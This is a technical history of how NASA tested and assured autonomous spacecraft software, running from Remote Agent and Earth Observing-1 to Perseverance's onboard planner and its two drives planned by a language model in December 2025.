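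The researchers took 12 real bugs from the program's development history and put them back. One served as a training example and another turned out to be unreachable, which left four deadlocks, one data race (two threads using the same variable without protection) and five errors in carrying out plans. Each two-person team received three successive versions of the program and had 16 working hours for each. One team used testing, another used runtime analysis, which examines a single run for signs that a different order of events could cause a failure, and a third used Java PathFinder. A fourth team analysed a C version without running it, but the researchers left this team out of the comparison because its code and target errors were different.

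The paper traces these seeded thread errors in detail:

| Seeded error | Testing | Runtime analysis | Java PathFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtler deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in all three versions | Found in the last version |

The runtime tool missed the most complex deadlock because it could detect only deadlocks in which threads hold locks that the others need. It could not detect those in which threads wait for each other's signals, as happened in flight in 1999.

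The runtime team did best at finding errors in how plans were carried out, mostly by comparing printed output with what the plan required, much as the testers did. It seldom used its tool for checking runs against logical formulas, because each plan needed new formulas. The testers set out to write bad plans but still missed two bugs that only malformed plans could trigger, because they did not work through the possible defects systematically.

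The researchers using Java PathFinder first gave it a simplified model of time in which the clock could show any reading at any moment. They soon found an error this way and spent hours establishing that the reported run was impossible, although the underlying error later turned out to be real. They then replaced the model with one that produced fewer false alarms but could hide errors. A mistake in the supplied program for generating plans also kept them from finding one bug until the last version. The tool was so slow that they kept it running nearly all the time for the later versions.

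Near the end, the testers changed thread priorities and inserted pauses to force unusual orders of events. This took little effort and uncovered two previously unknown deadlocks.

The experiment was small, and Brat and colleagues do not claim that its results generalise. Each team had only two people, so the effect of skill cannot be separated from the effect of method. The researchers had developed some of the tools, and one member of the Java PathFinder team had helped to build Java PathFinder. The seeded bugs, however, came from the development history, so conventional methods had probably found them once already, which should have favoured the testers. The teams also reported 18 errors that the researchers had not planted, possibly with duplicates, and nobody could sort these out well enough to count them. The advantage on thread errors is still believable because it follows from how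 the tools work as well as from the scores.

Afterwards the group combined the methods. Java PathFinder generated all plans up to a given size, together with the formulas that each plan's runs had to satisfy, and a monitor checked the executive's behaviour against those formulas. This removed the tedious work of writing formulas and covered the malformed plans that the testers had missed.

Writing those formulas is easier if the plan language has an exact meaning. PLEXIL, a plan language NASA introduced in 2005, represents each plan as a tree of nodes. A node is always in one of seven states, such as "waiting", "executing" or "failing", and a short list of conditions determines when it moves to another. Remote Agent had no such list, because part of a token's meaning was defined in the Executive's code.

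### What became of the coverage problem

In 2000, Smith and colleagues wrote that they knew of no coverage measure for planning systems. Khatib and colleagues were looking at the time for a set of properties that would guarantee a certain degree of coverage. Later researchers started from the requirements. In *Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)* (2007), Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat write flight rules in temporal logic and adapt a criterion called Unique First Cause. For each condition in a rule, it roughly requires a test in which that condition decides whether the rule holds.

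For the rule that the engine must be off while the camera takes a picture, one test requires a plan that takes a picture, so that the rule holds only because the engine is off. Another requires a plan that fires the engine, so that the rule holds only because no picture is being taken. An empty plan obeys the rule but meets neither requirement. Raimondi and colleagues turn each requirement into an extra goal, and the planner then constructs the test plan. *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, 2009) automated this method and tried it on a rover model from an international planning competition.

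This gives testers a definite point at which every stated rule has had a meaningful test, which Remote Agent's team lacked. It covers wrong plans much better than failures to produce a plan. The Planner bug that depended on three durations at once broke no flight rule, so tests derived from flight rules would not have specifically targeted that combination.

Tests that cover every rule do not give a failure rate either. Exhaustive checks make a failure rate unnecessary, but they are possible only for small models, single problems or plans up to a fixed size. Smith and colleagues had proposed planting known faults for planners. The rover study planted them in an executive, and it compared tools rather than coverage measures.

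## 2003 to 2026: later onboard planners and how they were assured

Members of the Remote Agent team reached opposite conclusions about how the experiment affected NASA. In 1999 Nayak and colleagues wrote that they believed NASA missions had become more willing to deploy highly autonomous systems. Their evidence was that the Deep Space 1 project had accepted a new scenario at short notice, and that Ames and JPL had nominated the software for NASA's Software of the Year award. Neither fact concerns a later mission, and the two centres were nominating their own work.

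Garret, who had designed the Executive's language, called the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" in the abstract of his 2012 talk. He gave this as the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since, although the NASA satellite Earth Observing-1 had been choosing some of its own observations since 2004. His narrower claim, that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since 1999, is easier to defend. According to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024), every Mars rover had used fixed command sequences for its daily planning until Perseverance switched to an onboard planner in October 2023, 24 years after Remote Agent flew.

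The long gap is consistent with Garret's view but does not prove it. His abstract offers no evidence that managers rejected autonomy because of Remote Agent, and he left for Google in 2000. Other obstacles included slow onboard computers and the cost of losing a spacecraft.

The experiment had some technical influence. Earth Observing-1 flew a successor to Livingstone from autumn 2004, and its testers varied a baseline scenario much as Remote Agent's testers had. But the spacecraft's planner and executive were different programs from Remote Agent's.

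### Three layers on Earth Observing-1

Earth Observing-1 had been in orbit since November 2000 when NASA began testing the Autonomous Sciencecraft software on it in March 2003. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, give the example of a volcano. The satellite photographs Mount Etna, the software looks for fresh lava in the image, and if it finds any, it plans another picture. The control software had three layers:

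| Layer | Response time | Work | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER, the planner | Tens of minutes | Schedules observations and radio contacts | Whether the schedule breaks any rule in its model of the spacecraft |
| SCL, the executive | Seconds | Turns each activity into commands | Whether conditions are right before each command, and whether the command took effect |
| Flight software | Within a second | Carries out commands | Whether a command from any source is dangerous |

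For example, the Hyperion camera could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. CASPER planned each "off" command within the limit. If the camera stayed on too long, an SCL rule switched it off, and the flight software could shut it down if SCL did not. Ground operators also checked each pair of "on" and "off" commands.

Unlike Remote Agent's Planner, CASPER kept a complete schedule, looked for conflicts in it, and removed them one at a time by moving, adding or deleting activities. A fully detailed plan for a week would have needed about 224 megabytes of memory, and the planner had 32 (Chien 2005), so it worked out the details only about six hours ahead.

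All the software's commands passed through a small bridge program, much like the RAX manager, that operators could close. The software also ran on the satellite's second processor, away from the main control functions.

### Checking the rules

CASPER and SCL each had a model of the satellite, and most of the development effort went into these models. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, describe how the team built and reviewed them:

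1. Collect the activities and limits from operations documents and earlier mission reports.
2. Have the software plan observations that the satellite had already made, and compare its commands with those the ground team had sent. A different order could mean a missing rule.
3. Go through the models line by line with the satellite's engineers and operators.
4. Ask specialists in each part of the satellite to list the ways in which the software could harm it, and add safeguards against each one wherever practical.

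Remote Agent's team could not take the second step because Deep Space 1 was a new spacecraft, whereas Earth Observing-1 had three years of operations to compare with.

The team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. This kept the two layers consistent, but a generated check repeats any mistake in the rule it came from. In an example from Cichy and colleagues, the rule's explanation requires Hyperion's cover to be open during calibration, but the rule and its generated check both require the value "closed". Either the explanation or the rule is wrong, and the generated check doesn't help determine which.

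A test oracle called the safety monitor was a better safeguard. Its developers wrote it without knowledge of either model. It compared the actual commands from each test run with the safety rules from the reviews, so it could catch an error that both models shared.

Even with only two values for each input, covering every combination would have taken 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) tests. The testers instead ran the baseline scenario, random variations of it, and cases in which the simulator changed the satellite's state without warning. In six months they simulated more than six years of operations. Before a version could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for a simulated year on workstations, a month on single-board computers with the flight operating system, and a week on the flight testbeds.

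The software had to meet the weakest of these standards, a week without failure, on the most realistic equipment. By the calculation used earlier for Remote Agent's ground tests, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with one failure every 56 hours. Cichy and colleagues acknowledge that much of the code's behaviour, including its timing, appears only on the flight processor and operating system. The satellite's safety therefore depended heavily on the lower layers.

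### Four problems in orbit

Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, describe four anomalies from the first year or so of autonomous operations:

| Date | Problem | Response | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2004 | SCL recorded a successful image-processing step as a failure | SCL blocked one later step and CASPER removed another | A bug in the flight software's handling of time |
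| 15 July 2004 | The transmitter did not switch on to send images to the ground | SCL refused to erase the unsent images | A wrong rule in SCL's model |
| 31 January 2005 | A planned radio contact did not take place | CASPER had deleted it from the schedule | Operators had switched the transceiver on by hand some hours before |
| 26 February 2005 | SCL missed a report that a camera cover had closed | SCL sent the "close" command again | A peak in processor load |

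None of these problems endangered the satellite, but the authors chose the cases, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them. In each case, a check or rule reacted to false or misleading information about the satellite. Adding checks makes dangerous commands less likely but unnecessary refusals more likely.

The July rule allowed the transmitter to switch on only if its voltage and current were already at working levels, which they reach only after it is on. This is the same kind of circular dependency as the deadlock between pointing and turning that Remote Agent's developers described in 1997. One test with a real transmitter would have exposed the problem, but the testbed had none, and the simulator always reported the "on" values, so the rule passed every test. The team fixed the problem by removing the rule.

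The team also dealt with the January problem by removing a rule from CASPER's model that allowed the transceiver to go only from off to on or from on to off. When operators switched it on for an unscheduled contact, the next planned "on" violated this rule, so CASPER deleted the planned contact. The operators later switched the transceiver off, but CASPER did not restore the contact because inserting it so close to its start time was risky.

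The February problem resembles the lost message in Remote Agent's second run. SCL waited only a limited time for confirmation and then repeated the command, which did no harm because the cover was already closed. Repeating the command is less suitable for an engine start, where it might do harm.

Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report that by April 2005 the software had taken more than 1,500 images and run for up to three weeks without a break. The satellite's operators had adopted it for normal operations.

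### What Perseverance's planner may decide

On earlier Mars rovers, a master sequence fixed when each activity started, when the rover slept and when its heaters ran. Planners on the ground could not predict the temperature or the length of a drive exactly, so they allowed generous margins. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities used 28% less than planned on average.

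Perseverance's onboard planner decides when activities happen, but people still decide what they are. Operators send up to 100 activities, each tied to commands that people have prepared. For each one they can set:

- a priority and a range of permitted start times;
- a cutoff, after which the rover stops the activity and runs its clean-up commands;
- the other activities that must have finished or succeeded first;
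- limits on battery charge and power.

The planner places activities in order of priority, giving each one a slot that satisfies the limits and moving on without backtracking. It also schedules heating and sleep. A separate program, the plan controller, starts each activity. It can bring an activity forward if the previous one ends early, or delay it if a motor is still too cold. If the delay becomes too long, the controller rejects the activity and the planner tries to place it in another slot.

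Unlike Perseverance's planner, Remote Agent's Planner could go back and change earlier choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top priority is a one-hour measurement at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, and the next is a photograph that must start by 10:15. If Perseverance's planner puts the measurement at 10:00, the photograph no longer fits and is left out. Remote Agent's Planner could have moved the measurement. Perseverance's operators know the order in which its planner works, so they can keep the photograph by giving it a higher priority.

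In exchange, the planner always finishes. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, outlines the argument that the size of the input limits how much work each part of the algorithm does. To make this true, the developers had to replace one calculation, a search for the right heating time, with a table lookup. Their formula for the running time has a term that grows with the cube of the number of activities. The planner considers only a limited number of activities at once. Remote Agent's testers spent most of their analysis time on searches that ran out of time, and this design removes that kind of failure by accepting poorer schedules.

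Operators can make one activity depend on another being "finished or not scheduled". For example, a photograph may be meant to follow a drive. If the condition is only "finished" and the drive is dropped from the schedule, the photograph never becomes eligible to run. With "finished or not scheduled", it can still run. Parjan and Gaines tested chains of activities in which one failed, overran or never started, and confirmed that the later ones ran or were dropped as intended.

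### Testing it and letting it take over

Perseverance landed in February 2021, and most of the software tests for the planner's first release took place in spring 2022. The testers could therefore convert real plans from the rover's first 600 sols (Martian days) and run them with the new planner in a simulator. They covered 154 requirements with 32 groups of tests and resolved 57 anomalies. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, which required the planner to coordinate with other software while the rover slept and woke.

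According to Chien's 2025 talk, more than 150 staff completed a training course before the planner entered use. The team rehearsed on a full-size copy of the rover on Earth, tried the planner on Mars three times between May and July 2023, and held a final rehearsal in August. By contrast, Remote Agent's short introductory run was cancelled because of the mission schedule, so its two-day run in control was also its first test in space.

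The planner took over on 5 October 2023. By 25 September 2025 it had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, and the rover had driven 17.4 kilometres under its control. Chien reports very few anomalies, none of which forced the team to return to master sequences. The team did return to them once, while the Sun lay between Earth and Mars and interfered with radio contact. If the plans are independent trials, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one plan in 130 would force a return because of an anomaly. This estimate leaves out smaller faults that operators worked around, and the data come from JPL, which built the planner.

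By December 2025 the record had grown to more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols, according to the abstract of a talk scheduled for 7 October 2026 (Chien, 2026). On average the planner revises its schedule 16 times a day.

### Two drives planned by a language model

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that on 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove along routes that a generative AI model had planned. The model was Anthropic's Claude, a vision-language model, which works with images as well as text.

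The model produced waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human route planners normally choose them. The model used images from a camera orbiting Mars and maps of the terrain's height, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence just drove NASA's robotic rover on Mars*. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude wrote the commands for a path of about 400 metres. The second drive was 246 metres long, according to NASA.

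The drives described in ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control For Two Days* were planned on Earth, and engineers checked the plan before they sent it, so the headline is misleading. The article itself describes the checks, and says that the rover's own navigation system, which processes images as the rover moves, took over from the waypoints.

Accounts of the check before transmission differ. ScienceAlert says engineers used the full-size copy of the rover at JPL. Particle.news' *NASA Publishes Details After Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars* says they used a virtual replica and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands would work with the flight software. The number of variables makes a software simulation seem more likely, though Particle.news is only summarising other reports. Such a check can catch a command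 that the rover would reject or misinterpret, but it is less certain to catch a route through soft sand if the simulated terrain comes from the same orbital pictures as the route. The rover's cameras provide separate evidence of the terrain.

NASA's map shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines, but the difference alone is not enough to tell whether engineers changed the waypoints or the rover steered around something. Two supervised drives show that the method can work, but they give little evidence of how often it would propose a bad route.

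### Four points from 1999

The later systems can be compared with Remote Agent on the matters that decided its flight:

| | Remote Agent | Earth Observing-1 | Perseverance's planner | December 2025 drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the plan? | The Planner's own test | SCL and the flight software, command by command | The plan controller, against limits set by operators | Engineers, with a simulation |
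| Who checks the code that runs it? | Testers; SPIN for one part in 1997 | Testers, with the safety monitor | Testers, with analysis tools | The rover's flight software already had its own tests |
| What happens if execution stalls? | The Executive waits until people notice | SCL times out and retries, or CASPER replans | A cutoff ends the activity and the planner reschedules | The rover's ordinary protection applies |
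| How do people handle late changes? | Before the flight, a board voted on each fix; during it, the Deep Space 1 project refused the patch | Workaround, patch or next release | Software fix or new operating rule | Engineers can correct a route before sending it |

Checks on the plan improved most. Remote Agent had a general off switch and fault protection, but no layer that rechecked every planned activity against the mission's rules. Earth Observing-1 had such a layer, and people did the rechecking for the December drives.

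Checks on the code changed less. The Earth Observing-1 team treated CASPER and SCL as mature programs and concentrated its tests on the models. For Perseverance, Chien lists code reviews, a static analyser and tools that watch a running program for memory errors. Parjan and Gaines write that the rover's flight software developers also used model checking, but do not say whether it covered the exchange of signals between the planner and the plan controller, which is the nearest counterpart to the code that deadlocked in 1999.

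Time limits would have turned the 1999 deadlock into a delay, and both later systems use them. They protect against an activity that never ends, but they do not help if the program that enforces them has stopped. Earth Observing-1's planner sent a heartbeat count to the ground, as Remote Agent's components did. According to Chien's 2005 article, if the planner entered an endless loop, the team could not tell from the data where in the code it was stuck. Remote Agent's heartbeats continued throughout the 1999 deadlock.

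Teams considering a late change still have to choose between living with known faults and risking unknown ones. On Earth Observing-1, the team could change a rule by sending a file and restarting the control software. A code patch altered the program in orbit and carried more risk of mistakes. A complete new version took three weeks to send, and the team sent only four in about 18 months. It had planned to repeat its exhaustive tests for every version, but they took months and found little, so it later tested mainly what had changed. This saves time, but it can miss timing problems that a change causes in unchanged code.

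Perseverance's testers reran a large share of their procedures when a new version of the flight software arrived. The developers also considered testing effort before they wrote the code. They had a way to predict how long each round of scheduling would take, which would have let the planner freeze only as much of the upcoming schedule as necessary. They decided the gain did not justify the extra complexity and testing, and used a fixed interval in flight instead.
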